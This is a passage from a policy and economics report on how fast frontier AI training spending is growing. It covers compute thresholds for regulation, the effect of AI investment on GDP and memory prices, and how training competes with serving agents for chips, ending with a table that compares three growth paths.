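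Fixed thresholds therefore cover more models than a regulator may be able to examine when spending grows quickly, and miss models that matter when progress comes mainly from better algorithms. A threshold defined relative to the largest run would keep the number of covered models stable, but as it rose, older models would no longer be subject to oversight even if they were dangerous. Scharre suggested that regulators may need to lower the threshold over time if 10²⁶ FLOP models turn out to be dangerous, but would have to raise it to cover only the most advanced models.

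OpenAI proposed limits on pretraining loss, which would still apply as algorithms improved. As Kaplan describes the proposal, developers would cross each limit only after reaching a set milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

### Growth, prices and a sudden fall

Total AI investment affects the economy more than the cost of the largest training run does. If a developer stops enlarging its training runs but buys just as many chips to run experiments and serve customers, economic output hardly changes.

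Investment adds to GDP growth only to the extent that it increases. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $96 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, an 84% rise. US GDP is about $8 trillion a quarter, so the increase was worth up to 1.2% of GDP. The contribution to US growth was smaller, because some of the money went to data centres abroad and GDP excludes imported chips. If half of the increase paid for American production, it directly added about 0.6 percentage points to growth, before adjusting for inflation.

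This contribution would disappear if investment stopped rising. Analysts forecast that spending by the five largest cloud companies will rise by about $320 billion in 2027 and change little after that. Under the same assumption about imports, this spending would add about 0.5 percentage points to US growth in 2027 and almost nothing in 2028, even though it would still be near its peak.

AI investment also raises the price of other goods, including for people who never use AI. Phones and computers use memory from the same manufacturers that supply it for AI chips, so their makers pay more when memory is scarce. The increase is proportionally larger for cheap devices. For example, if a $200 phone contains $40 of memory and a $1,000 phone contains $100, a 50% rise in memory prices that manufacturers pass on to buyers would raise the cheaper phone's price by 10% and the other's by 5%.

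A sudden fall in spending, which is possible but hard to predict, would reverse both effects. If the five cloud companies halved their investment from $1.1 trillion within a year, the cut would equal 1.7% of US GDP, or perhaps 0.9% after allowing for imports. Chip and memory producers in Asia would bear much of the rest. These figures leave out losses to shareholders and lenders, which could lead households and other businesses to spend less. Construction workers might lose their jobs, while AI services might get cheaper because memory prices would fall and the chips already installed could still serve customers.

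The damage would probably be worst after several years of rising growth, because the industry would be larger by then, with more workers, more debt, and more half-built data centres that depended on further growth.

### Training or serving customers

Every chip used for training is unavailable to customers, including those who run AI agents. A rough calculation shows how many agents a training run displaces:

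1. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter the model uses. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters at a time, which implies 9 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token.
2. Chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training. An H100 at 10% of its peak speed would produce about 110 tokens a second.
3. If an agent needs 50 tokens a second, one H100 can run about two agents.

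A 10²⁶ FLOP run on 32,000 H100s would therefore displace about 70,000 agents for three months. A run the size of Grok 4's would displace about 350,000. The world probably had 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025, which could have run about 36 million such agents if they had done nothing else. These estimates could easily be several times too high or too low, since smaller models need less compute and agents that read long documents need more.

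Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold a year, and such growth rates are more reliable than estimates of total capacity. Increased computing power accounts for a factor of 2.6, and a reduction in the computing power needed per agent accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. If chip spending stopped rising and computing power grew only 1.7-fold a year, capacity would still triple each year, provided these efficiency gains continued. Demand might grow faster, as total token use has recently risen about tenfold a year.

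The largest training run still uses only a small share of an AI company's compute. A run the size of Grok 4's might cost $1 billion at rental prices, or 2.5% of Anthropic's current annual compute bill of almost $40 billion. If that bill triples each year, the largest run's share after three years would be 0.4% on the falling path, 4% on the steady path and 12% on the rising path. A three-month run would use a larger share of the company's compute during those months, up to nearly half on the rising path.

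Slower growth in training costs wouldn't free many chips for customers right away, because developers could use the compute they saved for experiments, which take far more compute than the largest training run. On the rising path, however, customers could face higher prices or tighter usage limits during large runs.

### The three paths compared

| Effect | Falling growth (1.6× a year) | Steady growth (3.5× a year) | Rising growth (5× a year) |
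|---|---|---|---|
| Who can compete | A rival with a flat budget falls two months further behind each year (inference) | The same rival falls four months further behind each year (inference); leading open-weight models were mostly two to six months behind at release from 2024 to 2026 (data) | The same rival falls five months further behind each year (inference) |
| Compute thresholds | About 27 new models a year above 10²⁶ FLOP after three years (inference); most 2026 Claude models took no more than that (data) | About 42 new models a year (inference) | About 50 new models a year (inference) |
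| US economy | Little change if total AI investment keeps rising, but a loss of about half a point of growth if it levels off (inference) | Four companies' investment rose by up to 1.2% of GDP in a year (data); about half of that may have added to US output (inference) | A larger boost, dearer phones and computers, and a deeper slump if spending collapses (inference) |
| Chips for customers | Largest run takes 0.4% of a leading developer's compute bill after three years (inference) | Largest run takes 4% (inference); capacity for agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year (data) | Largest run takes 12%, and up to half of all compute while it lasts (inference) |
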